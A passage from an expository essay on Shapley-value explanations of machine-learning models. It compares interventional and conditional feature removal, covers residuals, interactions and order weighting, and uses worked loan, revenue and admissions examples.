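The choice of behaviour also determines whether a cut-off matters. The refused applicant had a credit score of 510, below the cut-off of 520. When the behaviour is the score, her income accounts for −30 points and her missed payments for −60, compared with an applicant who has average values and a score of 600. The behaviour can instead be the decision, coded as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Giving the average applicant only her income would lower the score to 570, and giving them only her missed payments would lower it to 540, so the bank would still approve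 in either case. Only the two together lead to a refusal, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. This answers the objection that Shapley values ignore the cut-off, provided that the user explains the decision instead of the credit score.

Different questions can have similar answers in practice. Covert and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then explained 256 people's predictions in 30 ways. Drawing the absent features' values independently instead of together hardly changed the explanations. But replacing absent features with default values or uniform random draws gave very different explanations from the other removal methods.

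### Setting an input or learning a fact

The dispute over interventional and conditional removal is largely about which question to ask. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real income from the number that someone enters into the model. The two normally match, but changing the entry changes nothing else about the person. To measure the effect of the first of three inputs, one therefore sets it to x₁ and draws the other two as they normally occur together:

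E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] × p(x₂, x₃)

Here Y is the model's output, "do" means setting an input, and the sum runs over the values of the other two inputs. The conditional version uses p(x₂, x₃ | x₁) instead, so it also includes the effects of input values that tend to occur with x₁. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

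Covert and colleagues give the main argument for conditional averaging. They treat the output for a coalition as a prediction of the outcome from partial information, and prove that only conditional averaging makes such predictions obey the laws of probability and match the distribution of the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* likewise classes the standard method as "off-manifold" because it produces inputs unlike the data.

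The applicant with a job and a clean record illustrates the difference. Suppose that 80% of applicants still have a job and half still have a clean record, but everyone with a clean record now also has a job. Every applicant with a clean record is then approved, so the conditional value of the coalition containing only the clean record is 1. Its interventional value is only 0.8, because that calculation includes people with a clean record and no job, who do not exist. The job's Shapley value is 0.0625 with conditional removal and 0.1 with interventional removal.

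The proof is decisive for someone who wants to know what information a feature provides, but it does not show how the model uses that feature. Covert and colleagues agree that interventional removal may be better for that purpose.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional and conditional scores are each right for some applications. They call interventional scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data, and they test their argument with one experiment for each.

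The first experiment used a model that predicted whether borrowers on LendingClub, a lending site, would default. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their means, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further when the ranking used interventional Shapley values than when it used conditional ones.

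This result was almost guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds, the experiment's measure of risk. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly that feature's interventional score, so no other order of changes can lower them faster. The experiment confirms that interventional scores describe the model, but it provides little evidence about whether they give useful advice, because it let applicants change any feature, including their age.

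The second experiment used real measurements of gene activity from patients with leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then trained a Lasso on the data, ranked the genes by conditional and by interventional scores, and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top of each ranking. More of them appeared near the top of the conditional ranking. A Lasso tends to keep only some of a group of correlated genes, and the others get an interventional score of zero even if they affect the response.

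Interventional scores for an Elastic Net, a type of regression that tends to spread weight over correlated features, did about as well as conditional scores for the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. A scientist who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method. Neither approach can prove that a gene is a cause, because a gene that merely correlates with a cause may also get credit.

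The loan experiment has a counterpart in tests of explanation quality, which also have to remove features somehow. Covert and colleagues ranked the pixels of 100 handwritten digits by Shapley value, removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the model's error along the way. A higher average error means that the ranking found pixels the model needed:

| Removal method behind the ranking | Test sets pixels to zero | Test uses a surrogate |
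|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.29 | 0.47 |
| Surrogate | 4.44 | 3.15 |

Each ranking scores best on the test that removes pixels in the same way as the method that produced the ranking. A benchmark therefore helps users choose between methods only if it removes features in a way that suits their question.

### What the axioms leave open

Shapley's axioms cannot settle the dispute, because they single out one set of scores only after someone has chosen a value function. Sundararajan and Najmi built a model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values gave the seven unused features nonzero scores, while single-baseline Shapley values gave them zero. Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms for their own value functions.

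Sundararajan and Najmi also object that two features can get different interventional or conditional scores even if the model treats them alike, as with the steady job and the clean record. Janzing and colleagues reply that this makes sense, because the value further from its mean contributes more to the output's distance from its own mean. Their reply is right if someone is asking why this output is unusual, but the difference in scores is misleading if they are asking whether the model treats the two features alike.

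Interventional scores tend to be more practical than conditional ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes two software packages for conditional scores, neither of which provides confidence intervals with established guarantees. The analysts studied by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found scores clearest in a third version, where the software draws every absent feature independently. When features are correlated, this version produces even more impossible inputs than the interventional one, so its clarity does not make it suitable for the analysts' question.

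### From questions to methods

The following table pairs common questions with suitable choices. For the last four, no removal method is enough.

| Question | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did each input move this output from the average? | Interventional | Output for this case | Shapley values |
| How much does learning each feature change the expected output, even if the model doesn't use it? | Conditional | Output for this case | Shapley values |
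| Why this outcome rather than a stated alternative? | Values from cases with the alternative outcome | Output or decision | Shapley values for each reference case |
| Which features guarantee this prediction? | Every possible value | Whether the prediction stays the same | Smallest sufficient set |
| Which features made this prediction wrong? | Interventional or conditional | Error for this case | Shapley values |
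| Which columns can we stop collecting? | Retraining | Error on new cases | Smallest set that keeps the error low |
| Which features carry information about the outcome? | Conditional or retraining | Error on the dataset | Shapley values |
| Which features work together? | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Scores for groups of features |
| Would a small increase in this feature raise the output? | **None** | Run the model on changed inputs | |
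| What can this person feasibly change? | **None** | Search for recourse | |
| What would happen in the world if she changed it? | **None** | Use a causal model | |
| Is this prediction correct? | **None** | Check it against other evidence | |

Abductive explanations are not among the 26 methods, but they fit the framework if removing a feature means trying every possible value instead of averaging. Some of the 26 methods search for similar sets of features without the guarantee. For example, minimal image representation looks for a small part of an image that preserves the classification, while Meaningful Perturbations looks for a small part that lowers the predicted probability of the class when blurred.

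Shapley values can be a useful shortcut for choosing columns, even though they split credit among duplicate columns. Covert and colleagues ranked 100 genes in several ways by how much each helped predict breast cancer subtype in 510 patients, then trained new models on the top 1 to 20 genes of each ranking. Shapley values of the dataset error, with a surrogate model to simulate removing genes, gave the best results overall. Ranking genes by the effect of adding each one alone did poorly, possibly because it ignores how genes work together.

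A single number per feature cannot show which features work together. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) therefore adds separate measures for individual features, groups, and interactions. The interaction measures capture synergy and redundancy within a group.

Explanations based on removing features cannot identify a feasible change either, but for a different reason. Removing a feature shows what the model does without that information, while a counterfactual explanation replaces the feature's value with a particular new one. Covert and colleagues argue that it would take many counterfactuals to show every feature's influence, and that Shapley values summarise many removals concisely. That helps someone studying the model, but a refused applicant needs only one change that she can make and that leads to approval. Finding it requires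 information about her options, which none of the three choices supplies.

### The 2026 checklist

Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional scores as the default for tabular data, computed with TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models. They advise researchers also to discuss conditional scores when the correlation between features is meaningful, for example when one column is a function of another. Their checklist for studies that report feature attributions has ten items:

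1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and how the study displays the scores
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function
5. how the method samples coalitions, or the path it follows from the baseline to the input
6. which axioms the scores satisfy
7. approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty
8. whether the scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomised
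9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply to the study

Sarpong and Commey give a short example of such a report for a credit-risk model that uses 14 columns. The report specifies the predicted probability of default as the output, 1,000 training cases as references, and interventional removal. It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It describes the computation as exact, with no sampling error, but that is true only for those 1,000 references, and another sample of 1,000 could give somewhat different scores.

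The checklist also helps when two methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring their approximation errors. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. Otherwise, their results may be correct answers to different questions.

The ninth item requires a measure of faithfulness but doesn't explicitly require researchers to report how that measure removes features, even though this choice reversed the ranking of methods in the experiment with handwritten digits.

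A larger gap is that no item on the checklist records what the reader wants to know. The first three items are headed as specifying the question, but they describe the quantity that the researchers explain. A bank could complete all ten items for the refused applicant's scores without telling her what change would get her approved. Sarpong and Commey exclude counterfactual explanations from their survey and present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

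Covert and colleagues' framework also specifies what a method computes but cannot determine which question a user should ask. They conclude that no single choice of behaviour is right, and although they consider the Shapley value the most complete summary, they acknowledge that simpler explanations may serve some users better. The bank's data scientists can choose among the rows of the table themselves, but the applicant usually gets whatever explanation the bank has chosen. The bank therefore has to find out what she wants to know before it chooses a method.

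## When is an average over coalitions the right answer?

An average over coalitions is the right answer when someone has to divide a whole difference among several contributors whose effects depend on one another, and has no reason to count one before the others. Accountants and analysts often face such tasks. A person who asks about a single prediction usually has no total to divide, and the average can then hide much of what the model does.

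### Dividing a gap

Suppose a shop sold 10,000 items at €2 each last month and 20,000 at €3 each this month. Revenue rose from €20,000 to €60,000, and the owner wants to know how much of the rise came from price and how much from volume. If she changes the price first in her calculation, price accounts for €10,000 and volume for €30,000. If she changes the volume first, each accounts for €20,000. Both calculations explain the whole rise, and nothing in the figures favours either order. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, €15,000 for price and €25,000 for volume.

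*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) describes the same problem for investment portfolios. Adding features in one fixed order accounts for the full performance, but another order gives different shares, so the method fails the paper's fairness condition. Averaging over all orders removes this dependence. According to the review *Shapley Explanations*, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed such an average in 1980 to divide the explained variance of a linear regression among its features, and the link to Shapley became explicit only in 1992. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) still interprets a feature's score as its average "lift" in explained variance.

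*shapr* (2025) presents software for computing conditional scores, which also describe how a prediction changes as someone learns facts one at a time. If a patient's test results arrive one by one and every order is equally likely, a result's score is the expected change in predicted risk when it arrives.

Sundararajan and Najmi regard the efficiency axiom as part of framing the attribution problem, because the aim is to divide up the entire difference. Anyone who shares that aim has a good reason to accept the axiom, but others may not.

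### What the scores recover from a model

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show what the scores contain for any model. They split the output into a constant, an effect for each feature alone, an effect for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i + Σ f_ij + … + f_{1…d}

Each term is the part of a coalition's value that its smaller coalitions don't already account for. For one feature and for a pair, the terms are

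f_i = v({i}) − v(∅)

f_ij = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

A feature's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in:

φ_i = f_i + ½ Σ f_ij + ⅓ Σ f_ijk + …

In a generalised additive model without interactions, only the first term remains, and the scores recover each feature's effect exactly. As with linear models, this holds for correlated features only if the scores are interventional. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model on travel data and ran the standard SHAP software on it, and the scores for the feature they plotted lay almost exactly on the model's curve. This is a strong argument for Shapley values, because a plot of the scores then shows the function the model uses, however curved.

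Two earlier examples show what happens when there is an interaction. One is the applicant with a steady job (feature 1) and a clean record (feature 2), and the other is the two-feature regression tree, in which feature 1 fixes the output:

| | Job and clean record | Regression tree |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| Feature 2 alone | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | 0.1 | −1/2 |
| **Score of feature 1** | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 |
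| **Score of feature 2** | 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 | 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 |

In the tree, feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero because its own effect and its half of the interaction cancel. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that individual Shapley values cannot show whether a model adds up separate effects or combines features in complicated ways.

They therefore propose n-Shapley Values, which give a separate number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1, these are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, each pair also gets its own number, and only interactions among three or more features are still spread over smaller groups. If no interaction in the model involves more than n features, the method recovers all the terms. For the tree, n = 2 gives 1/4, 1/2 and −1/2, so feature 1 no longer looks unused.

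The additional detail makes the explanation longer and harder to estimate. With ten features, n = 2 produces 55 numbers and n = 10 produces 1,023. In a test on chessboard-shaped functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect that a seven-way interaction existed. With too few samples, the estimates also included smaller interactions that did not exist. Some ordinary models, including a random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income, depend on large interactions.

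The terms also depend on the value function, since each value function splits the model differently. Bordt and von Luxburg do not claim that Shapley values suit every model.

### A product of features

The equal split is least informative when a model consists of nothing but one large interaction. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of d independent features that each average zero:

f(x) = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_d

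If any feature is absent, the expected output is zero. The last feature to join therefore gets credit for the whole output, and since every feature is equally likely to be last, each feature's Shapley value is f(x)/d. For the input (10, 0.1, 2), the output is 2 and each feature gets 2/3, even though the first feature's value is a hundred times the second's.

This is a defensible way to divide the output. Setting any one of the three features to its average would reduce the output to zero, so there is no reason to credit one more than another. But the scores do not show how the output would respond to a change in each feature. Raising the first feature by 1 increases the output from 2 to 2.2, while raising the second by 1 increases it to 22. The n-Shapley Values do not show this difference either, because even the full version contains only a single three-way term of 2.

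Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom. Without it, one could give every dummy feature zero and divide the total equally among the rest. For a linear model, that rule would be uninformative because it would give the same score to features with large and small effects. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for a model that multiplies its features if the reader wants to know which change would move the output most.

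### Contributions that cancel

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) lists cancellation among the basic defects of Shapley values for single predictions. The paper notes that cancellation cannot happen when the value function is the share of variance explained. Learning another feature never reduces that share, so there are no negative marginal contributions to cancel the positive ones.

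Positive and negative contributions can cancel because Shapley values average signed numbers. Whether this is a defect depends on the task. A shop owner who divides up a change in revenue wants gains and losses to offset each other, but the same offsetting can hide a feature's influence from someone who wants to know whether it played any part in a prediction.

Amoukou and Brunel's main charge is that the scores give weight to features that the model does not use for the case at hand. They illustrate this with a model that switches between two formulas:

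f(x) = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise

Suppose the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and x₆ is negative. The model then uses only features 1 and 2 in the sum. Feature 3 still changes the expected output by x₃/2 if it joins before feature 6, but not if it joins later, so its score is x₃/4. Feature 1 scores 3x₁/4. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 1, feature 3 scores 0.25 even though the model doesn't use it in the sum, which is more than feature 1's score of 0.15.

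In simulations with this model, Amoukou and Brunel checked how often the two features in use ranked highest, leaving out the switch. Shapley values identified 41% of them, and their own method, R-LOCO, identified 97%. R-LOCO groups cases in which leaving out each feature causes a similar loss of accuracy, then averages the losses within each group. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The formulas above imply that exact Shapley values would identify about 80% of the features in use, and random picks among the five features would identify 40%, so the 41% result is hard to explain by the averaging alone. The test also counts any credit given to features in the other formula as an error, which assumes one side of the dispute over relevance is right.

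### Shapley residuals

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure how much information the average leaves out. Their starting point is that a Shapley value describes a feature perfectly if the feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. The residual measures how far a feature is from this ideal, in three steps:

1. List the feature's marginal contribution to every coalition, and put zero wherever some other feature joins instead.
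2. Find the value function whose own changes come closest to this list, by least squares. Its value for the full coalition minus its value for the empty one is the feature's Shapley value.
3. Subtract those changes from the list. What remains is the Shapley residual.

The residual is a list of numbers, and its length as a vector (its norm) summarises them. With two features, the norm is half the difference between what a feature contributes when it joins first and when it joins second. It is also half the size of the interaction term in Bordt and von Luxburg's formula. Four examples show how it works:

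| Feature | Joins first | Joins second | Score | Residual norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Feature 1 of the regression tree | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Light in an office | 0.16 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Gender in an admissions rule | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The third row comes from a decision tree that Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues trained to predict whether an office is occupied. A light level of 320 suggests that someone is there if the time is unknown, but counts against it if the hour is known to be 10. The light level's score is near zero, but the residual indicates that the feature still matters.

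The last row comes from an invented admissions rule,

f(g, d) = g + d − 2dg

where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is 1 or −1 for the two departments, and a positive output means admission. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 gets an output of 0 and a rejection. If both features average zero and are independent, the average output is also 0, so there is no difference to divide and both features score zero. Yet a man applying to the same department would get an output of 2 and be admitted.

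Residuals can also distinguish models with identical scores. For the input (1, 1, 1) and independent standard normal features, the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both give every feature a score of 1. The residuals are all zero in the first model, but x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals in the second, where raising x₂ by 1 adds 2 to the output instead of 1.

Differences can cancel even when the residual is zero, because the value function averages over the reference distribution before the residual is calculated. The refused loan applicant had lived at her address for five years, exactly the average. She scores 20 points more for this than someone who has just moved in, and 20 points less than someone who has stayed ten years. These differences cancel in the average, but the residual is still zero because the model is additive.

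Computing exact residuals requires the value of every coalition, which limits them to about 20 to 30 features. *Shapley Residuals* leaves open whether people would make better decisions with the residuals.

### Why should every order count equally?

A bank's model receives all the features at once, so no actual sequence justifies the equal weights. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) treats the Shapley value as one of many random order values, which average marginal contributions over orders drawn from some distribution. All of them satisfy efficiency, dummy and additivity, because these axioms hold for each order and averaging preserves them. Of the Shapley axioms, only symmetry rules out unequal treatment. If loan officers checked the job first in 90% of cases, weighting the orders to match would give the job 0.11 instead of 0.15 and the clean record 0.49 instead of 0.45.

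The case for symmetry is that, without information that distinguishes the features, the result should not depend on which one is listed first. This is convincing for the shop owner, who has no reason to change the price before the volume, but less convincing when such information exists.

Efficiency is also part of the case for Shapley's weights. The Banzhaf value also treats features symmetrically, but it weights all coalitions equally. For the product of three features, it gives each a quarter of the output, so the shares add up to only three quarters. Someone who doesn't need the shares to add up has no obvious reason to prefer Shapley's weights.

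One can derive the Shapley value without the disputed additivity axiom, but not without some form of symmetry. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), a thesis, derives it from a theorem by the economist Peyton Young. It replaces additivity with a form of consistency, which roughly means that a feature's score must not fall if its marginal contributions don't. Lundberg and Lee had considered symmetry redundant in this approach, but the thesis keeps a restricted form of it. Some such condition is needed because scores computed by always adding features in the same order would satisfy the other requirements.

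People who know something about the order can use asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019. These can average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If one column is an exact copy of another and is known to be its effect, the original gets all the credit and the copy gets none. Kumar and colleagues consider this heavy dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation. But weighting all orders equally is also a choice, and it can be a poor one for someone who knows which feature causes which.

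Like Verdinelli and Wasserman, Amoukou and Brunel object to averaging over coalitions that predict poorly. The objection is weaker when the intermediate steps have a clear meaning. The shop never sold 10,000 items at €3, but its owner knows how much revenue that would have brought in. A model's expected output with most of its features missing is often harder to interpret.

### Tasks that call for a division

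A change in an average is a natural thing to divide among its causes. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) start from a question a retailer might ask: "Why did the mean inventory level go down?" Their method needs a causal graph showing which variables directly affect which others. Each variable has a mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how the mean changes. These changes depend on the order of replacement, so the method averages them over all orders. A bank could likewise divide a fall in its applicants' average credit score between changes in their incomes and changes in their payment histories.

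Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to the difference in income between men and women in 1994 US census data. Their graph has three variables, with education affecting occupation and both affecting income. Nearly all of the difference came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. The contributions of education and of the income mechanism were close to zero. With only three variables, the graph cannot separate other influences, such as working hours. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how well the method holds up when the graph is wrong. Their simulations provide little evidence about averaging over orders, because the target was a simple sum, for which every order gives the same contributions.

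*Privilege Scores* (2025) measures the gap between a model's prediction for a person's actual features and its prediction after removing the causal effects that the analyst regards as sources of privilege. Shapley values then divide this gap among those effects. The analyst chose which two predictions to compare, so the total gap is meaningful to her before any calculation.

In such cases the user wants what the axioms require, which is full division and equal treatment. Researchers also cite the axioms as a reason to measure feature importance with Shapley values, and Whitehouse and colleagues report that others have found them naturally desirable for this purpose. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) are more sceptical in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which are useful only if people know which question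 they answer. They argue that attribution methods give such different results that they cannot all formalise the same idea of importance. This is a good reason not to present a Shapley value simply as a feature's importance. It is a weaker objection to using Shapley values to divide a specified gap, because the user then knows what the numbers are shares of.

Many questions about models do not involve a gap, such as what the refused applicant should change or which columns a model can do without. Kumar and colleagues add questions that developers ask, such as whether a feature was processed incorrectly or whether the model relies on a spurious correlation. The scores may prompt an investigation, but they do not clearly answer any of these questions.

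Fairness is another example. Bordt and colleagues warn against taking a zero score for a protected trait as proof that a model is fair, and recommend measuring fairness directly. The auditor must choose that measure carefully too. Under the invented admissions rule, men and other applicants have the same overall admission rate if they apply to both departments in equal numbers. The auditor finds the discrimination only by comparing the rates within each department, where one group is always admitted and the other never is.
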